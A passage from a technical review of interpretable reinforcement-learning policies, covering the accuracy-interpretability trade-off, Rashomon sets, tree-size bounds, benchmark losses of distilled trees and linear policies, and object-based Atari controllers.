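None of these studies tested whether readers notice that a policy is wrong, which is the most useful thing they could do for safety. Predicting an action is a poor substitute, because a participant can get every question right without noticing a mistake in the tree. Suppose someone has swapped two actions in the heating tree, so that a cold room gets low heat in freezing weather and high heat in mild weather. For a room at 17 °C with −4 °C outside, a participant would trace the tree, answer "low" and be marked correct.

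To notice the fault, readers would have to compare the rule with what they know about heating. In the best example so far, Marton and colleagues were reading their own model, SYMPOL's tree for a grid task, when they saw that it had no rule for finding the goal. A proper experiment would involve planting faults in some trees and counting how many people find them, with and without time to watch the controller run. Variable names would matter far more in such an experiment than they do for tracing. If someone swapped two actions in the Ms. Pac-Man tree, even a reader who knew the game well could not tell from the tree.

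## Must a transparent policy perform worse?

People find small trees easier to follow than networks, but small trees may achieve a lower return. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Most of the debate is about prediction, where a model's answer in one case does not affect which case comes next, so not every argument applies to controllers.

### Rudin's claim

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table of ages and prior offences. On such data, she writes, simple models often predict about as well as neural networks or large collections of trees. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin's three-rule list uses only age, sex and prior offences, yet it had similar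 error rates on data from a Florida county. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

Readable models can also help people improve the data or the training task. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Similarly, in control, SYMPOL's wall-following tree led Marton and colleagues to change the training task. But a network can also train on the corrected data or task, so this benefit is a good reason to read a tree during development and a weaker reason to use the tree as the controller.

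Rudin also distrusts evidence for a trade-off when it comes from comparing modern networks with the much older CART. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) criticises one of CART's inventors for judging all decision trees by the ones CART produces, since a better tree may exist that CART cannot find. Her objection applies to control, where most distilled trees come from CART. For example, on Vos and Verwer's XOR problem, VIPER's entire loss in performance came from its search.

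### Why the larger class cannot lose

The opposing argument takes one line. Let Π be the set of all policies under consideration and Π_T the readable ones among them. For any fixed objective, such as expected return,

best return in Π_T ≤ best return in Π,

because the best readable policy also belongs to Π. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, make this argument for classifiers, and it holds for any definition of "readable". It covers trees and networks because a large enough network can reproduce any tree with fixed actions, except perhaps in states exactly on a threshold. A small network may not be able to, so the argument does not rank a particular small network above a particular large tree.

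The best transparent policy can perform as well as the best policy of any kind. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as arising when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones, and measures it by the accuracy lost. In control, the equivalent is the performance lost by restricting the model class. That loss was zero, to two decimals, in five of the 13 problems on which Vos and Verwer tested their eight-leaf trees.

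The inequality also compares the best members of each class, which training may not find. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into the lowest error possible in its class and the extra error from learning on limited data. Restricting the class can't reduce the first part, but it may reduce the second. Suppose the best possible network is wrong in 10% of cases and the best small tree in 12%. After training on a small dataset, the network might be wrong in 16% of cases and the tree in 14%, so the tree would be more accurate. With far more data, the network might reach 10.5% and the tree 12.1%, so the network would be more accurate.

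This advantage of simple models is smaller in control, because a simulator can supply as much data as the designer has time to generate. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), more complex models can be more accurate when the function to learn is complex, the data cover the range of each variable well, and there are enough data to fit a complex model. A good simulator can meet the last two conditions, so the remaining question is whether the task needs a complex rule. Generalisation matters again if the real machine differs from the simulator.

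Training also involves a search, and the restriction can make this easier or harder. In LavaGap, SYMPOL's tree beat a network that had trained badly. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case where the restriction makes the search harder. Their example uses rules that answer "yes" when all the conditions in at least one of three groups hold. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule in this form. Any such rule can be rewritten as a long list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition is met if any one of three alternatives is true. An efficient algorithm can learn rules in this longer form, but with 20 yes-or-no variables it has to choose from 64,000 possible conditions. Since both forms can give exactly the same answers, requiring the short one doesn't lower the accuracy a rule could reach, but it makes the search infeasible.

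### Many good models

The subset argument does not say how often the price is zero. Rudin's answer relies on the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In machine learning, it means that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models f in a class whose training loss L is close to the lowest:

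L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ,

where θ is the loss that the user will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

If the Rashomon set (the nearly optimal models in a class) is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose 1% of all models in a complex class are nearly optimal, and 500 simple models are spread through the class as if drawn at random. The probability that none of the 500 is nearly optimal is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random drawing is artificial, so they also prove that a large enough Rashomon set contains several simple models under two more natural conditions: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and models with similar outputs have similar losses.

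The set is difficult to measure, but it is probably large if very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting. A search for a simple model is then more likely to succeed.

In her 2025 essay, Rudin traces large Rashomon sets to noise. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so no model can predict perfectly. Noise also makes complex models generalise worse, which gives users a reason to choose simpler ones. She adds that the effect may be weaker where the input fully determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Complex networks dominate on such problems.

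There can be many good policies for reasons specific to control. Some states are so rare that the action there hardly affects the return, and in others several actions are almost equally good. Different routes may also lead to the goal in the same number of steps. The choice among good policies can matter a great deal, as in Andriushchenko and colleagues' example, where only one of two optimal policies fitted in a small tree.

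The rest of the argument applies less well to control. Randomness in a simulator makes the best action less difficult to find than noise in data makes the best prediction, because the designer can average over more episodes. The argument also assumes that similar models have similar losses, which holds much less reliably in control because one mistake can lead to others. A simple policy very close to a good one may therefore perform badly, as with Garrido-Merchán's crashed landers.

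Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found a Rashomon effect in control, but under a stricter definition. Their policies had to visit the same states and take the same actions, differing only internally, for example in which inputs most affected the output. They trained several networks on the actions of one optimal policy, starting from different random weights, and used a model checker to confirm that the behaviour was identical. Different networks can therefore implement the same behaviour, but this is no reason to expect that a small tree can too, since a tree usually becomes small by behaving differently where that barely reduces performance.

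### The evidence from tables of data

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin's claim in its cautious form. Much of the evidence concerns generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per variable:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A reader can plot each curve in a generalized additive model (GAM) to see how that variable changes the prediction. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of variables. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes GAMs that predict about equally well but have visibly different curves, and Rudin's argument depends on this multiplicity of models.

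*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but perform worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many variables. It also reports that gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, generally beat deep networks on tabular data. A simple model that matches a neural network on this kind of data may therefore still perform worse than the best black box.

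*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. It cites earlier work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off between interpretability and performance, but its own benchmark includes no black boxes, so it cannot measure how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model. It does show that the choice of readable method matters. On the 137 datasets with numerical targets, a modern kind of GAM and short formulas found by automated search did best, ahead of decision trees. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently ahead.

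Older comparisons found small performance losses, which may be acceptable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which random forests, another method that combines many trees, beat the main readable model by less than 5% in accuracy on average. Work by Hand, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

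The 2026 benchmark also leaves out tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can predict on a new one from its examples. Simple models that match older black boxes may not match these networks. The networks may also help improve readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them as teachers to choose which combinations of variables a GAM should include.

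Cart-pole and LunarLander have the kind of inputs Rudin describes, since positions and speeds are meaningful variables. But they lack the noisy outcomes her explanation depends on, so the success of transparent models on tabular data is only indirect evidence about these two tasks.

### An optimal tree for every maze

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a decision tree can perform optimally in one family of control problems. An agent moves on an integer grid with d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles. Each move changes one coordinate by 1 and loses the agent one point, and a move into an obstacle leaves the agent where it is. An oblique tree always reaches the goal in the fewest possible moves, with a depth of O(log k + 2ᵈ), where O means "up to a constant factor".

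The proof builds the tree:

1. Extend every face of every obstacle across the whole maze, and add lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into regions that are either entirely free or entirely blocked. The points where lines from all d dimensions cross are the corners.
2. Within a free region, the agent can walk straight to any of its corners, of which there are at most 2ᵈ.
3. Some shortest path always goes to a corner of the current region first and then from corner to corner. The goal lies on a line in every dimension, so any path must reach such lines eventually. The agent can make those moves early, inside its own region, without hitting an obstacle or lengthening the path.
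4. Only the corners now matter, and there are finitely many. A standard shortest-path algorithm computes the distance V(c) from each corner c to the goal.
5. The tree finds the agent's region by repeatedly halving the list of lines in each dimension. It then compares the region's corners two at a time and heads for the one with the smallest total of distance to the corner plus V(c).

Suppose a region stretches from 0 to 6 in x and from 0 to 4 in y. The corner (0, 0) is 12 moves from the goal, and the corner (6, 4) is 5 moves from it. From a point (x, y), the route through (0, 0) takes x + y + 12 moves, and the route through (6, 4) takes (6 − x) + (4 − y) + 5. The route through (0, 0) is shorter if x + y is below 1.5, so a single oblique test decides between them. An agent at (2, 1) heads for (6, 4) and reaches the goal in 12 moves instead of 15.

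Like the Rashomon argument, the proof relies on having many roughly equally good solutions to choose from. A maze usually has many shortest paths, and the construction uses those with a simple structure.

In two or three dimensions the result is strong, because the depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. But the whole tree can be far larger than its depth suggests. With ten obstacles, each dimension has up to 21 lines, which create 43 possible positions on or between them. The construction then needs up to:

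| Dimensions | Tests to find the region | Tests to compare corners | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 1,849 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 79,507 |
| 10 | 60 | 1,023 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Each region needs at least one leaf, so even the two-dimensional tree may be too large to read in full. In ten dimensions, even a single path is too long to follow comfortably. (The first column of tests grows as d log k. The published bound omits the factor d, which doesn't matter when the number of dimensions, d, is fixed.) Mansour and colleagues do not claim that their trees are as shallow as possible, so a better construction might avoid the exponential growth.

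The oblique tests are easier to interpret than most oblique tests, because each compares the lengths of two routes. A reader still has to trust the distances V(c), which come from a separate calculation. The theorem requires a complete map and nearly predictable movement. It allows moves that fail at random and leave the agent in place, since such failures slow all routes equally. It doesn't cover sideways slips, as in Frozen Lake, or a machine with momentum.

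### A simple rule that needs billions of leaves

Some readable forms carry a provable cost. Suppose the ideal controller sets a motor's force to

u = g(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d),

where each of the d state variables lies between −1 and 1 and g is a fixed number. An axis-aligned tree with constant leaves must match this force to within an error e in every state. The minimum number of leaves follows from four steps:

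1. Each leaf covers a box with sides l₁, …, l_d. Within the box, u varies by g(l₁ + … + l_d).
2. One constant can stay within e of all these values only if they span at most 2e, so l₁ + … + l_d ≤ 2e/g.
3. The box's volume is the product of its sides. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a product with a limited sum is largest when all the sides are equal, so the volume is at most (2e/(dg))ᵈ.
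4. The whole state space has volume 2ᵈ. Dividing this by the largest possible volume of a leaf gives at least (dg/e)ᵈ leaves.

With g = 10 and e = 0.1, a tree needs 100 leaves for one variable, 40,000 for two, and 2.56 × 10¹⁰ (400⁴) for four. With four variables, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of leaves by 16. No training method can avoid this, because the leaf requirement comes entirely from the model class.

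This drawback is specific to this kind of tree and doesn't apply to transparent models in general. An oblique tree with constant leaves can test the sum directly and needs only dg/e = 400 leaves for four variables. A tree with one linear leaf is exact, and so is a GAM whose curves are straight lines. A person can read all of these rules, and the linear one is the shortest.

### Why a good return may need less accuracy

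The calculation demands the same accuracy in every state, which the return rarely does. Take the case of one variable, where x is a machine's distance from its target and each step changes x by −0.1u. The ideal rule u = 10x brings the machine to the target in one step, and copying it to within 0.1 takes 100 leaves. Now consider a tree with three:

```
if x ≤ −0.25:     u = −5
else if x ≤ 0.25: u = 0
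else:             u = 5
```

From x = 1, the ideal force is 10 but the tree applies 5, an error 50 times the permitted one. The machine still moves to 0.5, then to 0, and stays there. From any starting point between −1 and 1, it comes within 0.25 of the target in at most two steps, because the tree can correct the remaining distance after each new measurement. If the task is to stay within 0.25, the three-leaf tree performs almost as well as the ideal controller.

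A tree can also use small boxes in the states that matter most for the return and large ones elsewhere. Small errors in the force may reduce the return very little. If the Q-value changes smoothly and peaks at the ideal force, the loss from a small error grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error one tenth as large causes about one hundredth of the loss.

How much this helps depends on the objective. From x = 0.7, the three-leaf tree moves the machine to 0.2 and leaves it there. If the reward fell with any deviation from the target, the tree would lose reward at every remaining step of the episode. Avoiding that loss would require more leaves near zero or a linear leaf.

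## How much performance do transparent policies lose in tests?

Transparent policies lose very little return on the simplest standard tasks and about half of it on some simulated running robots. Most of the evidence comes from distillation studies, which compare a student policy with the teacher it copied. The measured loss therefore depends on how good the teacher was, how large the student was allowed to be and how well the copying worked, as well as on the task.

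### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison in 2025. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 simpler policies for 16 tasks. Roughly 35,000 were for eight classic control tasks such as cart-pole and LunarLander, 5,000 for four simulated robots, and 400 for four Atari games with object coordinates as inputs. The simpler policies came in 15 types: a linear policy, axis-aligned and oblique trees in five sizes each, and four small networks. The largest trees had 128 nodes, and the largest network had two hidden layers of 16 units.

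For each task, Kohler and colleagues picked the best student of each form and ran it for another 100 episodes. The second run matters because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

On classic control, the students almost always matched their teachers. On the robots and the Atari games, they did worse on average, even with the best imitation method for each group. These averages cover all 15 forms, and trees with only four nodes lower them. The best students did better. For example, some fairly transparent ones solved HalfCheetah.

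No form of policy was best on every task. Networks tended to earn the highest returns on classic control tasks, and trees on Atari games. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing return, and a small network offered the best compromise between return and transparency. On Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the most complex students failed to solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that restricting a policy can help it generalise. But the teacher was itself a network that played Pong well, so the student networks must have failed because of their small size or how they were trained.

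In Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables, no student reached the threshold of 2,000 points. The small networks failed too, so the result isn't evidence of a weakness specific to trees. Kohler and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of variables, but Seaquest also has 18 actions, three times as many as Pong, and each imitation method had only five runs on each game, so the cause is hard to isolate.

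"Solved" is a weak standard for the robot tasks. Kohler and colleagues lowered some of the usual thresholds, which they found too strict, and used 3,000 for HalfCheetah, 2,000 for the walking robot Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper, and 300 for Swimmer. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) tested a controller that ignores the robot's state. It moves each joint along a sine wave, and a simple motor controller keeps the joint close to that path. With three million training steps, it averaged 4,003 on HalfCheetah, 2,500 on Walker2d, 2,056 on Hopper and 357 on Swimmer. If the two teams used comparable versions of the tasks, a policy can pass all four thresholds without using the state.

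The study has two further limits. Trees of 128 nodes are small for this field. Also, every student learned by imitation, so the scores don't separate performance lost because of the type of model from performance lost because training didn't find the best model of that type.

### Larger trees on the same tasks

Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. They distilled ten teachers and reported the following returns. The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations across test episodes:

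| Task | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −86 ± 44 | −84 ± 25 |
| MountainCar | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −207 ± 212 | −174 ± 107 |
| LunarLander | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
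| Walker2d | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The trees lose 44% of the teacher's return on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably responsible. That is plausible, because a HalfCheetah controller must drive six joints, and a tree with 1,024 constant leaves can produce at most 1,024 combinations of forces. But they did not test larger trees on these tasks, and part of the loss may come from copying the teacher.

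Swimmer is also a robot, but its tree loses no performance. This is less impressive than it looks, because the sine-wave controller, which uses two waves of the same frequency with one shifted against the other, scores 356, about as much as the network and the tree.

On LunarLander the tree beats its teacher by 84 points, but this doesn't show that trees are better than networks at landing. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The teacher was also weak, since other networks in this literature score between 220 and 260 on the task. It assigns a probability to each action, so it may sometimes have drawn a poor one at random during the test, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state.

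The effect of size becomes clearer when pruning shrinks one tree step by step. On the continuous version of LunarLander, the return went as follows:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

As the tree shrinks, the return falls by almost 100 points and then recovers. A larger tree can always reproduce a smaller one, so a 116-leaf tree can earn at least the 206 points that a smaller tree earned. Allowing for noise in the averages, about 68 points of the 116-leaf tree's loss must come from the search. The 32-leaf tree, with 3% of the original leaves, also passes the usual threshold of 200 for this task.

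### Two trees for HalfCheetah

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues reported a loss of only 4% on HalfCheetah, where VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and its teacher 4,189. Ringer and Tokic measured a loss of 44%, so the comparison might suggest that VIPER copies far better, or that a large enough tree loses almost nothing.

The two results are not strictly comparable. VIPER's tree had 4,879 leaves (9,757 nodes), nearly five times the later limit. Its teacher earned less than half the reward of the later teacher, which was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that does particularly well on this robot. A slower gait may be easier to copy. Bastani and colleagues did not report how much the reward varied between episodes, and the versions of the simulated robot may differ.

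The ranking reverses when the trees are compared by absolute return. The later tree earned 5,023, more than both VIPER's tree and VIPER's teacher, with about a fifth as many leaves as VIPER's tree. A percentage of the teacher's return measures how well a tree copied its teacher, but a user choosing a controller needs to know the return itself and the best return that any available policy achieves.

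### Linear policies on walking robots

The claim that simple policies can match networks on robots goes back largely to Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their policies were linear, with only 102 coefficients for HalfCheetah. They trained the policies without a teacher, by a method called augmented random search:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero.
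2. Draw a random change to all the coefficients, and run one policy with the change added and another with it subtracted.
3. Repeat this for many random changes, and keep those that produced the highest returns.
4. Shift the coefficients towards the better policy of each pair, by an amount that grows with the difference in return.
5. Return to step 2.

The program also rescales the state variables to similar ranges and adjusts its step size to the spread of the returns. Mania and colleagues found linear policies with high returns on all six standard robots. They knew of no published scores higher than theirs on Walker2d or a simulated humanoid.

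Five years later, Raffin and colleagues tested the same method on five of these robots, with ten runs of a million steps each. The table sets their averages beside the best linear policies from 2018:

| Task | Linear, best of 2018 | Linear, later test | SAC network, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 365 | 267 | 240 |
| Hopper | 3,909 | 2,538 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,722 | 2,195 | 10,538 |
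| Walker2d | 11,389 | 444 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 5,146 | 1,241 | 4,514 |

The first column shows what a linear policy can achieve, but it is not a fair comparison with the network's average because it holds the best result over many settings and runs, often after much longer training. Linear policies have scored both 11,389 and 444 on Walker2d. Small differences between versions of the task cannot plausibly explain such a gap, so nearly all of the later shortfall comes from the search for a good policy. Mania and colleagues had seen the same problem when they trained with 100 different random seeds. About 70% of the runs succeeded on most robots, but only 20% did on Walker2d.

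HalfCheetah is the exception, because even the best linear policy found earned far less than the network. Mania and colleagues also reported a large gap, with about 5,000 for linear policies and 11,500 for SAC after ten million steps. Nobody has proved that a linear policy cannot run faster, so part of the gap may exist because the search missed better linear policies.

A high return on these robots does not always mean good walking. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points. Random search learned to do this, and Mania and colleagues had to remove the bonus during training. Some of their humanoids then hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Recht (2018) concluded in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than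 with learning to walk. This weakens the case for linear policies on real robots, and equally the case for networks with high scores on the same tasks.

Other tests of linear policies have given mixed results. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) reports that linear policies trained by imitation performed reasonably well, except on Ant and the humanoid. In *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023), a linear policy was among the best at making a simulated four-legged robot jump on the spot.

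More recent linear policies let the coefficients change over time. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained a simulated human to copy recorded movements, including a backflip and parkour. At time t the policy sets the target angles of the joints to

target = Kₜ · state + kₜ + recorded angle,

where Kₜ is a table of coefficients and kₜ a list of fixed corrections. A network produces both from the recorded movement alone, without seeing the simulated body's state. Once the movement is fixed, the policy is therefore a sequence of linear rules. It performed as well as an ordinary network and sometimes better, which surprised Xie and colleagues. The recording does much of the planning, however, and the policy is hard to read as a whole. At 30 updates per second, a two-second movement can involve 60 different tables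 of coefficients.

### Costs that the average return hides

Two policies with similar average returns may differ in how often they fail. In Ringer and Tokic's results, the tree's returns varied more than the teacher's on eight of the ten tasks and equally on the other two. On cart-pole, the teacher kept the pole up for all 500 steps in every episode, while the tree averaged 488 with a standard deviation of 59. One failure in every 25 episodes, at around step 200, would produce these figures. That failure rate may be unacceptable even though the average return is only 2.4% lower. On Walker2d, the tree's standard deviation is more than half its average return, so it must often have done far worse than its average.

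Trees with constant leaves also struggle to hold a machine still. In the earlier example, where each step changes a machine's distance x from its target by −0.1u, the three-leaf tree could leave the machine 0.2 away, a steady-state error. A tree with only two leaves never lets it rest:

```
if x ≤ 0:  u = −5
else:      u = 5
```

At x = 0.2, the tree applies a force of 5, which moves the machine to −0.3. The tree then applies −5, which returns the machine to 0.2, and the cycle repeats forever. Engineers call this repeating motion a limit cycle and the rapid reversals of force chattering. A linear leaf avoids both problems because its force shrinks to zero as the machine reaches the target.

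An upright pole is harder to hold than this machine, because any small tilt grows if the controller does nothing. A tree with constant leaves must keep pushing the pole back and forth. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) reports this behavior in a tree of depth 7 distilled from a network. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that one test could use both. They also added noise to the network's actions while collecting data, so that the data would include recoveries from disturbances.

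The tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect return. But the network held the pole almost still, while the tree let it swing continually from side to side and kept reversing the force. The reward did not reflect this difference because it was one point for every step on which the pole stayed within about 0.21 radians (12 degrees) of upright. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that reversing the force so often could wear out real hardware.

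The reported swing of about ±0.5 radians is impossible if the pole never exceeded the 0.21-radian limit, so the size of the steady-state error remains unclear. The paper also describes the bounded swing as mathematical proof of stability, but 50 simulated episodes cannot prove how the pole would behave from every starting state.

Even a reward that penalises effort may barely penalise chattering. Pendulum subtracts 0.001 times the square of the torque from the reward at each step, and the torque cannot exceed 2. A controller that reversed the full torque at each of the 200 steps would lose only 0.8 points to this torque penalty, less than 1% of the teacher's total penalty.

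Networks can also chatter, as Raffin and colleagues found when they trained a SAC network to make a four-legged robot walk. It reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation, but on the real robot its rapidly changing commands caused jerky movements, and the speed fell to 0.04. The sine-wave controller was slower in simulation, at 0.55, but reached 0.36 on the real robot because its commands were smooth. Xie and colleagues say that the linear policies of 2018 relied on unrealistically fast leg movements. Smoothness therefore depends on the reward and the training as well as on the form of the policy.

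Xie and colleagues smooth a policy by penalising its sensitivity, meaning how much the action changes when the state changes slightly. This would not help a tree with constant leaves, whose sensitivity is already zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the action jumps. Al-Tamari and Kadour instead suggest filtering the tree's output so that the force changes gradually. But as Xie and colleagues point out, a filter also delays the response to a disturbance. That delay could make the pole fall. Linear leaves avoid the jumps within each region but make the tree somewhat harder to read.

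### Losses by kind of task

Both the size of the loss and its likely cause vary with the task:

| Kind of task | Loss in return | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Small finite problems with a proved best tree (Vos and Verwer) | At most 5% with eight leaves | Model class |
| Cart-pole, Acrobot, MountainCar | 0–3% for distilled trees (Ringer and Tokic) | Occasional failed episodes |
| Balancing with a continuous force | None if the reward counts only survival (Al-Tamari and Kadour) | Constant leaves cause swinging and switching that the reward omits |
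| LunarLander | From a gain of 84 points to a loss of 26 for distilled trees; a loss of 298 for SYMPOL's | Mostly the search and the choice of teacher |
| Swimmer | None for a distilled tree | A fixed rhythm is enough |
| HalfCheetah and Walker2d, trees | 44–54% with up to 1,024 leaves; 4% for a larger tree with a weaker teacher (Bastani and colleagues) | Unclear, probably too few leaves in part |
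| HalfCheetah and Walker2d, linear policies | 79–86% after a million steps (Raffin and colleagues) | The search on Walker2d; unclear on HalfCheetah |
| Pong with object coordinates | None for VIPER's 769-node tree | – |
| Seaquest with object coordinates | No tree, linear policy or small network reached the threshold (Kohler and colleagues) | Unclear |

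## What happens when the inputs are images or text?

The trees that played Pong and Seaquest received the coordinates of objects rather than the picture on the screen. For such a tree to use a picture, a program must first turn it into coordinates, and that step is often harder to make transparent than the tree's decision.

### Why a tree over pixels is unreadable

Networks for Atari games usually receive the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. A tree could test these numbers directly, with rules such as "if pixel (41, 63) is brighter than 0.5, move up". The test is easy to follow, but the pixel may be bright because it shows the ball, a paddle or part of the score. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable, and cutting it down to three tests would not make it decomposable.

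The tree would also have to be large to play well. Suppose the ball covers one pixel somewhere on the screen, and the paddle should move up if the ball is in the upper half. A dark pixel rules out only one position for the ball, so in the worst case the tree has to check all 42 × 84 = 3,528 pixels in the upper half one after another. If the ball's height is available as a variable, one test is enough.

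### Naming the objects first

The usual remedy is to split the controller in two. An extractor turns the image into a list of named objects, and a transparent policy acts on the list. In Atari research, a tool called OCAtari supplies the list by reading the objects' positions from the simulated console's memory. This method is almost perfectly accurate, but it involves no image recognition.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built controllers called SCoBots on this plan. A concept bottleneck is a stage where a model must express its input in concepts that people can name, and the later stages receive nothing else. SCoBots have two bottlenecks and then a tree:

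1. The object extractor lists each object with its class, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. The relation extractor applies fixed formulas to the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from these values.

Delfosse and colleagues obtained the tree by training a small network on the objects and relations, then copying it with VIPER. In a skiing game, one of the tree's rules is to steer right when the skier's horizontal distance from the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

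The second stage matters more for trees than for networks. Without it, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while the networks did clearly worse on only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions by itself, but an axis-aligned tree needs many tests to approximate it.

Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots performed at least as well as networks trained on pixels in all nine games, and better in five. The comparison favours SCoBots, because OCAtari supplied them with the objects while the networks had to find them in the images. Some of the networks were also weak. On Kangaroo, SCoBots averaged 4,050 and the pixel network 790, but the same training algorithm reached 13,297 on an older version of the benchmark with different settings.

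Choosing the variables by hand can also lower performance. In Boxing, SCoBots averaged 97 with all the concepts and 69 after Delfosse and colleagues removed those they considered unimportant. This loss is unrelated to the size of the tree, because no policy can react to something its inputs leave out.

### The agent that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, readable concepts helped Delfosse and colleagues find a mistake that nobody had noticed. They followed one decision through the tree and saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. This happened because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

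The researchers then tested the agents on two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in the other, it stops moving after it returns the ball. When the opponent was invisible, both SCoBots and pixel networks fell to the level of random play. This suggests the pixel networks had learned the same shortcut, but it didn't show up in the usual explanations. Maps of the most important pixels highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

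To correct the agent, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Anyone could have tested a network with an invisible opponent, but the idea for the test came from reading the tree. As with SYMPOL's wall-following tree, the people who found the fault had built the model themselves.

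Named objects also make it easier to add rewards, though not to choose the right ones. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they also added a reward for speed, the agent averaged a score of −6,530, compared with −23,004 without the extra rewards and −4,336 for human players.

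### Correcting a program by hand

Kohler and colleagues made similar corrections without retraining. Their 2024 method, INTERPRETER, distils a network into an oblique tree and prints the tree as a Python program. It first removes variables that never change, which reduces Seaquest from 172 variables to 54. It then gives CART the difference between every pair of remaining variables as an extra input, which adds 1,431 inputs for Seaquest. Without the first step, the computer ran out of memory on the larger games.

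With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. The differences were essential, since no axis-aligned tree came close to the teachers. These programs also used OCAtari's objects, so the results show how well a small program can act on a correct list of objects, not how well it can play from the screen.

The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues print has six if-statements and scores 15.5 out of 21. One of them checks the opponent's height, so this program also relied on part of the shortcut. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that line. The program then played as well as before in the normal game and no longer failed when the opponent stood still. The old threshold still worked, presumably because the two heights are nearly equal in normal play.

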